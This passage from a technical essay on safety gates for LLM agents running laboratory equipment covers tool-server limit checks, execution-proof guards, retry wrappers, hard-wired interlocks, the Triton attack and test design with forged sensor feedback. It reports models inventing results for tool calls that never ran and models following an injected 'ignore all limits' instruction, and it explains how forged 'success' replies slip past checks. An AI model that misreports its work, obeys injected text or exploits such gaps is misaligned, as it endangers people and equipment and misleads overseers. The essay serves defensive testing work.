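| Separate safety system | Its own sensors | Someone with its programming access, or someone at the equipment |
| Hard-wired switch | One physical quantity | Someone at the equipment |

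Blocks closer to the equipment are harder to bypass but can generally check less evidence. A flow switch responds only to flow, while a harness can compare flow, motor current, temperatures and the procedure, so the two work well together.

A gate can reliably block a step only if it covers every route to the device. The Model Hardware Standard lets agents send commands through MCP, a command line or code files. A gate in an MCP server would not stop a heater command that the agent sent through a code file. Anthropic says the driver's reference file lists the safety limits that "will be enforced", and a limit that the driver enforces should cover all three routes.

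An experiment at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility, compared the prompt with the tool server. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that analyses X-ray data with 61 tools, 13 of which control motors. Before the tool server sends a motor command, it runs five checks in ordinary code. These cover the permitted range, limit switches, size of the move (no more than half the motor's travel), speed, and duration of continuous motion.

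The team wrote 50 scenarios in which the agent should refuse to move a motor, including contradictory orders and an injected instruction to ignore all limits, and gave them to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the safety rules appeared only in a prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, with at least one from each model. Nine of these commands were very large moves, four had targets out of range, one followed an injected instruction, and one involved several motors at once. When the tool server ran the checks, no trial produced a dangerous command.

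The zero is expected, because the code rejects every move over half the range, no matter who requests it. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that capable models sometimes break a clear written rule. The exact failure rate is uncertain, since the failures come from a single pass through the scenarios on a simulated controller.

The checks compare a command with fixed limits and the state of the motor, so they might not detect a limit switch that falsely reported "clear". The scenarios tested dangerous requests, and none of the eight types Tripathi and colleagues list is a forged reading.

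### Proof that a tool ran

Another gate in APEXA applies to the agent's reports. When Tripathi and colleagues asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a complete report with a table of results, file sizes and a statement that two files were identical, although the commands had never run and the files did not exist. One cause was that the service connecting the agent to the models could drop a tool call without reporting an error, and the model then described the expected result.

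The guard compares the model's reply with a record of what the software executed. If the reply contains a tool call but no tool ran in that turn, the harness withholds the reply, adds a correction to the model's input and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, the harness sends the user a message that nothing was executed. Models write tool calls in slightly different formats, so the software also has to recognise the variants, or it could miss a call.

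In the coolant installation, this guard would stop an agent from reporting a flow of 2.3 litres a minute when its call to the flow meter never ran. As described, though, the guard responds only to replies that contain a tool call, so an agent that wrote "the flow is 2.3" without attempting a call might get past it. The heater gate avoids this gap because it takes its own readings and does not rely on the agent's report.

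The guard also can't show that a result is true. Tripathi and colleagues give an example from their own field, where some programs that fit a model to X-ray data need a starting value. If that value is poor, the program may report success and return a number close to it that the data hardly affected. A flow tool that returned a stored value of 2.3 would also pass the guard, and so would one that an attacker had altered.

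APEXA does check some results for plausibility. In a series of calibrations on real data, it rejected two whose geometry was physically impossible. Such a check, like the range limits described earlier, would accept a forged flow of 2.3 litres a minute.

### Checking before a retry

A lost reply creates a different problem, because the agent may repeat an action that has already happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call, to prevent this. They consider four kinds of failure:

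- The connection times out after the tool has received the command, so the action may have happened.
- The action has succeeded, but a check made too soon still shows the old state.
- Only part of the action has happened, sometimes with a report of complete success.
- Another agent or program has changed the state since the agent last looked.

After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits and checks the postcondition. The check returns true, false or unknown. The wrapper repeats the action only if the result is false, and it attaches an idempotency key, which lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeated request. A dispenser that supported such keys would not add a second 5 millilitres after a lost reply. If a device does not support them, the check still gives some protection.

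The team tested the wrapper on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They used three fault levels, with the chance of a timeout rising from 5% to 35%. Gemini Flash-Lite attempted each task 25 times at each level with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for 300 runs in all. The table shows how often the task succeeded and how often the agent repeated an action that should have happened once. The p-value is the probability of a difference in duplicates at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

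| Task and fault level | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
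| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in all settings, but two of the six p-values are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison also slightly favors the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking. Duplicates still fell in every row, and the effect was large where faults were common.

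A separate test suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. On the customer task at the medium level, success was about 58% with plain retries, 72% with the full wrapper and 80% with a version that checked but never retried. Duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20%, respectively. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. But for an irreversible physical action, checking and then asking a person looks like a better default than checking and retrying.

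The wrapper has a serious gap in its defense against spoofed feedback. The algorithm that Mansoor and colleagues print checks the postcondition only after an ambiguous reply, and ends the procedure at once if the reply is "success". An attacker who forges "success" from the pump therefore gets past the wrapper more easily than one who blocks the reply. The algorithm would also accept an action that is only partly complete when the tool reports success, a failure that Mansoor and colleagues list themselves.

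The remedy is to check the step's postcondition after every reply, which takes one extra reading per step. In the simulation, the check could read the true state of the task, although it sometimes did so too early. In a laboratory, the check needs a separate channel from the replies, or whoever forged the reply can forge the reading as well.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

The tests above all ran in software. According to noze, the only published evidence that MHS blocks unsafe actions on real equipment comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, relaying a report in *Nature*, names the researchers as computational biologist Jose Lugo-Martinez and his doctoral student Sina Barazandeh.

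Their setup had a liquid dispenser, a plate reader that measures the samples, a robot arm that carries plates between them, and cameras. Three computers with incompatible interfaces controlled these devices. The arm received commands through files placed in a folder, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only on-screen controls. Connecting everything took about eight hours. Digital Trends reports that a Claude Opus 4.8 agent ran the experiments.

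The researchers then created six faults, and the system blocked all of them before any device moved:

| Fault | What the gate above would return |
|---|---|
| Plate missing | Refuted |
| Plate rotated | Refuted |
| Plate reader busy | Refuted |
| Emergency stop active | Refuted |
| Camera disconnected | Unknown |
| Device unreachable | Unknown |

The last two rows are encouraging because the system stopped when evidence was missing as well as when it was bad. Several of the faults involve more than one device. For example, the arm should not deliver a plate while the plate reader is busy. noze attributes the blocking to limits that the drivers enforce, but the researchers also wrote software to coordinate the devices, and it may have done some of the blocking.

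In all six cases, the fault was real, and the system presumably received either a true report of it or no report. None involved a false report that everything was ready, such as an old camera image of a plate that somebody had since removed. The pilot therefore supports the claim that MHS can respond to real faults, which is necessary, but it doesn't test resistance to spoofing. Six successes are also a small sample, as noze points out.

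The same agent checked the quality of its results. Its first dose-response measurement fitted the expected curve poorly because the highest concentration had saturated the reading. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the run. Starting over works when a failure ruins only one plate, but there is no such remedy for a heater that has run dry.

### Checks before anything runs

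Some errors can be found in the plan before any device reports anything. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026), GPT-5 turns a written procedure into structured steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks that they are complete, consistent and in the right order. A program with fixed rules then converts them into robot commands. The system can run a correct procedure, but because both demonstrations passed on the first attempt, they don't show how many incorrect ones it would catch.

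Rule checkers can also block a step, without using a language model. A typical rule is that a device's door must be open before a robot arm reaches inside. Researchers in one chemistry laboratory went through three months of recorded robot commands to find such rules, some of which would apply to any automated laboratory and others only to that one. In the coolant installation, one line of code could require a pump command before the heater command. This rule would catch an agent that skipped the pump command, but not one that started the pump with the valve closed.

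A digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, can catch errors that depend on shapes and movements. Li and colleagues list PRISM among the checks that can replace physical trials. This system runs a proposed laboratory procedure in a digital twin to find collisions and misplaced steps before the instruments carry it out. But the twin contains only what somebody has put into it, so if the simulated valve is open, the simulated coolant flows regardless of the real valve's position.

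VERID, the system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), reduces this problem by checking commands again, against the current state of a live digital twin, just before it sends them to a real liquid-handling machine. How much this helps depends on how the twin is updated. The twin will repeat the agent's mistake if it records every acknowledged command as having had its intended effect, and a spoofed sensor will make it wrong too if it updates from sensors.

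Human confirmation is often the weakest evidence in these checks. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) explains that someone has to place plates, tips and reagents on the machine by hand, and that a correct layout depends on the user confirming it. A plate in the wrong slot can cause a collision. Clicking "confirm", like a pump's "OK", is an acknowledgement and doesn't prove the physical state.

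A camera and a model that interprets its images could replace that click, but the evidence for such judges is mixed. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of whether models can recognise failed robot tasks, in which the best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector with a score of 0.77 could provide an additional reason to block a step, but its approval alone shouldn't be enough to let a heater turn on.

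### A flow switch in the heater's power circuit

Industrial machines had gates long before agents existed. *Interlocks and Fault Handling*, a guide to the control of inspection machines, distinguishes a permissive, which is a condition for starting, from an interlock, which forbids an action. Coolant flow has to be both, so that the heater stays off until there is flow and the interlock cuts the power when the flow stops.

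Software can block a step until its prerequisites are proved, but the simplest version needs no software. A flow switch contains a paddle or piston that the moving liquid pushes aside, which closes an electrical contact. An electrician wires this contact into the circuit that holds the heater's main relay closed. When the flow falls below the set value, the contact opens, the relay releases, and the heater loses power. Repeated "heater on" commands from the agent then have no effect. An attacker on the network has no reading to forge, because the switch sends no message.

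The circuit should also fail safe, so that a broken wire or a loss of power opens the relay just as a loss of flow does. Some failures can still keep the circuit closed when there is no flow. Dirt can hold the paddle in the "flow" position, and the relay's contacts can weld together after years of use. People also defeat interlocks, usually because a faulty switch is holding up their work and they can bypass it with a short piece of wire.

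Checking the flow switch before every run, while the pump is off, shows whether it is stuck closed. Its contact should be open, since there can be no flow. If it is closed, the gate should block the run. A cut-out on the heater's surface that opens at a fixed temperature protects against a failed flow switch because it responds to heat instead of movement. The cut-out needs its own relay, because if it shared one with the flow switch, a single welded relay would disable both protections.

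Hard wiring is inflexible. Changing the limit from 2 litres a minute to 3 means adjusting or replacing the switch, and a procedure with 40 prerequisites would need an impractical amount of wiring. It makes sense to use hard wiring only for the few conditions whose violation could injure someone or destroy equipment, and to handle the rest in software.

### What standards and the law require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety systems in process industries such as chemical manufacturing and oil refining. It distinguishes a plant's ordinary control system, which keeps the process running, from its safety system, which brings the process to a safe state when something goes wrong. Designers must keep the control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless they build the control system to the safety standard too.

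The principle also applies to sensors. If a device's failure could both cause a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it, the standard allows the two systems to share that device only if an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. Suppose the agent regulates the pump using the same flow meter as the heater's cut-off. If the meter sticks at 2.6 litres a minute, the agent may slow the pump to bring the reading down to 2.3. The cut-off never acts because the reading stays at 2.6 while the real flow falls. Giving the cut-off its own flow switch avoids this.

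An LLM agent belongs on the ordinary control side of that division, because nobody could currently demonstrate its reliability as the standard requires for a safety function. The same reasoning applies to a heater on a laboratory bench, although the standard wasn't written for one. The standard's 2016 edition also requires an assessment of security risks to the safety system.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. They must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. A manufacturer that sells a machine with an agent interface would struggle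 to argue that a forged flow reading was unforeseeable.

The regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and intended for temporary laboratory use, which could cover a home-made coolant installation. But a person who substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, can take on the manufacturer's duties. Whether adding an agent is a substantial modification depends mainly on whether it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures.

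### Triton and attacks on the gate itself

An attacker who can make the gate falsely return "proved" can mislead the rest of the installation, which relies on that result. This happened, or nearly did, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

The plant had a separate Schneider Electric safety system of the kind IEC 61511 describes. Attackers moved through the plant's network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they installed malware, later named Triton, that could read and change the controllers' programs. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed programming.

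In August 2017, some of the controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the malware. The attackers had probably not intended the shutdown. With more care, they could have left the controllers appearing to work normally but unable to respond to a dangerous pressure or temperature. The United States later attributed the attack to a Russian government research institute and charged one of its employees.

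Triton is a good argument against relying on one programmable gate, even a certified one. The safety system was meant to be separate, but the attackers reached it through a network path. The attack is a weaker argument against using gates at all, because it took skill, time and access to a specific computer, whereas one forged number can mislead an agent without a gate. When the controllers failed, they also triggered a shutdown, which exposed the attack.

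In the coolant installation, the agent's computer should have no way to reprogram the gate. If the agent needs the reason for a refused request, the gate can send its status out over a one-way connection. Any key switch that blocks programming should stay locked, and someone other than the agent should keep the key. The flow switch should remain in the power circuit even if the software gate is excellent, because the switch has no program for an intruder to change.

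## How should an installation be tested?

The builder of the coolant installation needs to know whether the agent and the gate together keep the heater off when the feedback is wrong. Normal runs can't show this because all their feedback is true. The tester has to run the same task many times, supply false feedback in some runs, and compare what the heater did with the real flow.

### One task under six conditions

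The agent receives the usual pump and heater instruction in every trial. Only the equipment and the reports change.

| Condition | True flow at the heater | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful feedback | Rises to 2.3 litres a minute within 8 s | The true readings |
| Honest fault | 0, valve closed | A true reading of 0 |
| Forged completion | 0, valve closed | A reading of 2.3 |
| Delayed report | 2.3 at 15 s, then 0 after the valve closes at 20 s | The reading from 15 s, arriving at 45 s |
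| Replay | 0, valve closed | Readings recorded during an earlier good run |
| Conflicting reports | 0, valve closed | Flow meter 2.3, motor current too low |

The heater should stay off in the last five rows, so an agent that never heated anything would get them all right. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, uses matched pairs to keep such an agent from scoring well. The two trials in a pair have the same instruction and layout but differ in one fact that changes the correct action. The system gets credit only if it acts correctly in both. For the pump, the tester would pair each closed-valve trial with one in which coolant flows.

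Some pairs are impossible to get right, for example when someone forges the reading of the agent's only flow meter. A score of zero on such a pair means the installation needs another source of evidence.

Running a simple program through the same trials is also useful. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, did this with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. A scripted controller and a planner using the language model Llama 3 faced the same faults with the same random seeds. In the 60 trials without corrupted planner output, each succeeded 33 times, and their outcomes matched in every trial. Joy could therefore attribute those failures to slipping grips and unreachable targets, not to the model. For the pump, the comparison program could read the flow once and heat if it was at least 2. If replay fools both this program and the agent, the evidence is probably too weak,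 but if an honest fault fools only the agent, the problem is in the agent.

Each trial should start with the agent's memory empty. Otherwise, a forged report in one trial may make the agent suspicious in the next, as happened to the coordinating agent in the home-network study.

### Recording the true state

The tester needs a record of the real flow that the agent cannot read. This is easiest in simulation, where the flow is a variable in the program. Li and colleagues note that studies of this kind rarely report whether the agent can see the judge.

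After simulation, the tester can use the real pump with the heater's power disconnected. A lamp in the heater's place shows when the heater would have come on. Since nothing gets hot, software has to supply the temperature readings a real heater would produce, or the agent may notice something odd. The tester should reconnect the heater last, after checking the flow switch and the temperature cut-out separately.

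On real equipment, the record can come from an extra flow meter connected to a data logger with no network connection. The same logger should record the voltage at the heater's terminals, so that one clock times both the flow and the heating. If two loggers had clocks that differed by two seconds, the tester could not tell whether the heater came on a second before or a second after the flow became sufficient.

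The tester should also log the false reports as the agent received them. Joy specified sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so every delay was 0.5 seconds. All 15 runs with the language model succeeded because the resulting error of 2.5 centimetres was within the gripper's tolerance. Without a measurement of the actual delay, these runs would have seemed to show that the agent could withstand a delay of 1.5 seconds.

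A full log also includes every tool call and every gate decision. Tripathi and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of agents operating instruments did not check whether a reported result came from a tool call that actually ran.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, demonstrate what can be learned from the order of messages. They tested agents on simulated airline and retail tasks. In one set of trials, the software blocked a change to a flight reservation but reported success. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

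- In 57 runs, the agent never saw evidence against the report.
- In 27 runs, the evidence appeared only after the agent had used the report.
- In 17 runs, the agent had the evidence beforehand and used the report anyway.

The first two groups show the need for a check before the next step, while the third suggests that the model had trouble using evidence it already had. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obtained the evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time.

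In a related test, when He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A tester should therefore use the exact prompts and tool descriptions planned for the real installation, and repeat the test if anyone changes them.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition for the coolant installation |
|---|---|
| Rate of premature steps | Share of trials in which the heater came on while the flow was below 2 litres a minute |
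| Rate of needless holds | Among trials in which the flow became sufficient and stayed so, the share in which the heater was still off at the deadline |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of a fault or false report until the agent or the gate flags it or removes the heater's power |
| What stopped the step | In each trial where heating was unsafe: the agent made no request, the gate refused it, a hardware interlock cut the power, or nothing stopped it |

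An average time to detection is misleading if it leaves out the trials in which the agent missed the fault. Suppose an agent notices a loss of flow after 5 seconds in one trial and 9 seconds in another, and misses it in eight more. The average is 7 seconds, even though the agent missed 80% of the faults. It is better to report the share of faults that the agent or gate caught in the time available before damage occurs, which was about 60 seconds for the uncooled heater discussed earlier.

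The last measure matters because a good gate can hide an agent's errors. If the agent requests heat in 40 of 100 trials without flow and the gate refuses every request, the rate of premature steps is zero, but safety depends entirely on the gate. If a careful agent makes only three unsafe requests in 300 trials, the gate has been tested only three times. The tester should therefore also run the gate against a program that keeps requesting heat regardless of the readings.

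### Successful tasks with unsafe steps

Many evaluations measure only whether the agent completed the task. Consider a hypothetical test of 100 trials in which an agent must warm a sample to 60 °C within five minutes. Coolant usually arrives 8 seconds after the pump starts, but in half of the trials a sticking valve delays it to 30 seconds. A hasty agent always switches on the heater one second after starting the pump. A patient agent waits until the flow meter and the motor current have agreed for ten seconds, but in ten trials this never happens.

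| Result in 100 trials | Hasty agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100 | 90 |
| Premature steps | 100 | 0 |
| Needless holds | 0 | 10 |

The hasty agent runs the heater dry for 7 or 29 seconds. The metal warms by about 2 °C a second, so it gains 14 or 58 °C, which is not enough to damage it. Then the coolant arrives and the sample reaches its target temperature. The hasty agent is better if completed tasks are the only measure, but it started heating without coolant every time and would destroy the heater the first time the valve stayed closed.

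*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts success and safety violations separately. Language models write programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run equipment such as conveyors and grippers, and the benchmark runs the programs in a simulated plant. It has 100 tasks and 473 combinations of task and operating conditions, such as different response times. Violations include operating a device without its interlock and sending it conflicting commands. The table gives some results for tasks that involve moving workpieces.

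| Model and difficulty | Success | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, easy | 97.83% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, hard | 27.87% | 32.24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hard | 22.13% | 54.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, hard | 4.37% | 53.10% |
| GPT-4o, medium | 1.04% | 0% |

On the hard tasks, Gemini's programs succeeded about five times as often as Claude's but had nearly the same violation rate. GPT-4o's programs had no violations on the medium tasks but completed almost nothing. An agent that never switches on the heater would get a similar result. The violation rates exclude programs that never ran.

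In one example that closely resembles the hasty agent, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands came in the right order.

Two features of PLCWorld would be useful in the pump test. A run continues after the agent claims to have finished, so the evaluator also catches later violations. This matters because a heater can lose its coolant after that claim. Kim and colleagues also tested the evaluator with 542 deliberately faulty programs, and it caught each one under at least one condition. For the pump, a script that heats immediately and one that never heats would be good first tests of the evaluator.

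The tester should also write the pass conditions independently of the agent. In one PLCWorld case, a language-model system wrote both a program and the properties used to check it. The program would not release a workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. The checks contained the same mistake, so the program passed them and then waited forever.

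### How many trials?

A few successful trials prove very little. If the chance of a premature step is p in every trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An installation that heats too early in about 39% of runs still has a 5% chance of passing six trials in a row.

| Trials without a premature step | 95% upper bound on the rate |
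|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of trials with no premature steps, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A single premature step in 300 trials raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, all six faults were blocked, but six trials are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

The bound applies to each condition separately. If the tester divides 300 trials equally among the six conditions, each gets 50, and the bound for each is about 6%. Lowering every bound to 1% takes 1,800 trials, or 60 hours at two minutes each, which is a strong reason to run most of them in simulation. The gate in the earlier example, with only three tests, would have a bound of 63% even if it passed them all.

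The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Joy, using a slightly different method, gives an upper limit of 43.4% on the success rate after no successes in five trials. But in the trials with unreachable targets, the five runs at each setting ended with the same placement error because the model and the physics behaved the same way each time, so they provide little more evidence than a single run. For the pump, the tester should therefore vary the filling time, the valve position, the timing of the false report and the wording of the instruction.

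### An attacker chooses the worst case

Random faults occur at random times, but an attacker can look for a time when a false report will make the installation fail. Suppose the tester starts a false report at 30 different moments, ten times each. The installation always fails at one of these moments, perhaps just as the agent finishes reading the flow, and never at the others. The average failure rate is 10 in 300, or 3.3%, but an attacker who knows the right moment succeeds every time.

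An average over random faults therefore doesn't estimate security. The tester should report the result for each condition, including the worst, and have people with full knowledge of the harness and the gate search for weaknesses. Searching can make an attack much more effective, as it did for the misleading roof signs described earlier when the researchers optimised their wording and colours. If the worst condition had only ten trials, its result may be partly bad luck, so the tester should repeat that condition with new trials.

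Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. This is another reason to measure detection as well as prevention.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on 11 families of tasks, from photographing documents to running a simulated biology laboratory. As in the pump test, the agents could not see the true state or the scoring rules. In the biology laboratory, the agent handles liquids, checks the results through camera images, and has to cope with missing supplies, delays and operations that only partly work. Scores in the laboratory ranged from 58.97 to 85.21 out of 100.

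These scores are weighted averages, not pass rates. Reaching the right liquid state counts for 30%, checking the state through the camera for 20%, fault recovery and efficiency for 15% each, and safety and low-level commands for 10% each. An agent could lose every point for safety and still score 90. Dai and colleagues also define a strict pass that excludes any run with a safety violation, but their main results for the biology laboratory use the weighted score.

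It is also hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model rather than the harness. Before each operation, the harness checks that the agent's observation is recent enough and that the devices are being used in the right order. It also checks liquid volumes and contamination rules. A model that tried to act on an old image could still score well if the harness stopped it. Separating their contributions would require knowing how many requests the harness refused. The agent software also affected the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.96 with one agent program and 85.21 with another, though each combination had only 10 to 30 cases.

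Another family of tasks takes place in a simulated home where conditions keep changing while the agent reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored 95.15 there but met all the timing requirements in only 8 of the 15 tasks that had them. Agents often scheduled an action, but the device was not in the required state at the next checkpoint.

Labference separately assesses whether the system selected the right operation, executed it, and completed the task. A completion score combines all three. So far, Labference's published results cover selection and completion on one task. In that task, a simulated balance holds a sample of unknown mass, and the robot has to add the one weight that brings the reading to a target.

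| System | Trials | Right weight selected | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| Controller driven by a GPT model | 10 | 100% | 80% |

The first two are robot policies, models trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, so their results are weak evidence about LLM agents. In one failure, π0.5 needed to add 10 grams but placed the 100-gram weight on the balance. It had grasped and moved the weight, so better motor control would not have helped. The GPT controller always chose the correct weight but sometimes dropped it.

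Labference doesn't yet test the effect of slow decisions, because the simulation pauses while the model computes. The GPT controller needed about 30 minutes of computation for each trial of 50 seconds of movement. At that speed, a flow reading in the coolant installation would be too old to use long before the agent finished computing.

All the sensor readings in PLCWorld and Labference come from the true state of the simulated equipment. SSCBench forges completion reports, but only in software tasks, and Alpha delays observations without forging them. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) comes closer to spoofing physical feedback, with an attack that leaves the user's task unchanged but gives a robot's language model false text about the surroundings. The attack is meant to cause a verifiable change in the final physical state. A check of the final state alone would miss a heater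 that ran dry for seven seconds and then cooled down.

A tester could build the missing test by adapting PLCWorld, whose code is public. In each cycle, the simulator updates the true state x and calculates the sensor readings h(x) from it. The tester would add a function A that can replace, delay or replay those readings:

y(t) = A(h(x(t)))

The agent would receive y, while the evaluator would continue to read x. The tester would also have to replace the prewritten control program with a live agent and keep the simulation running while the agent reasons. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, so the installation would still need trials that use a real pump, with the heater disconnected.
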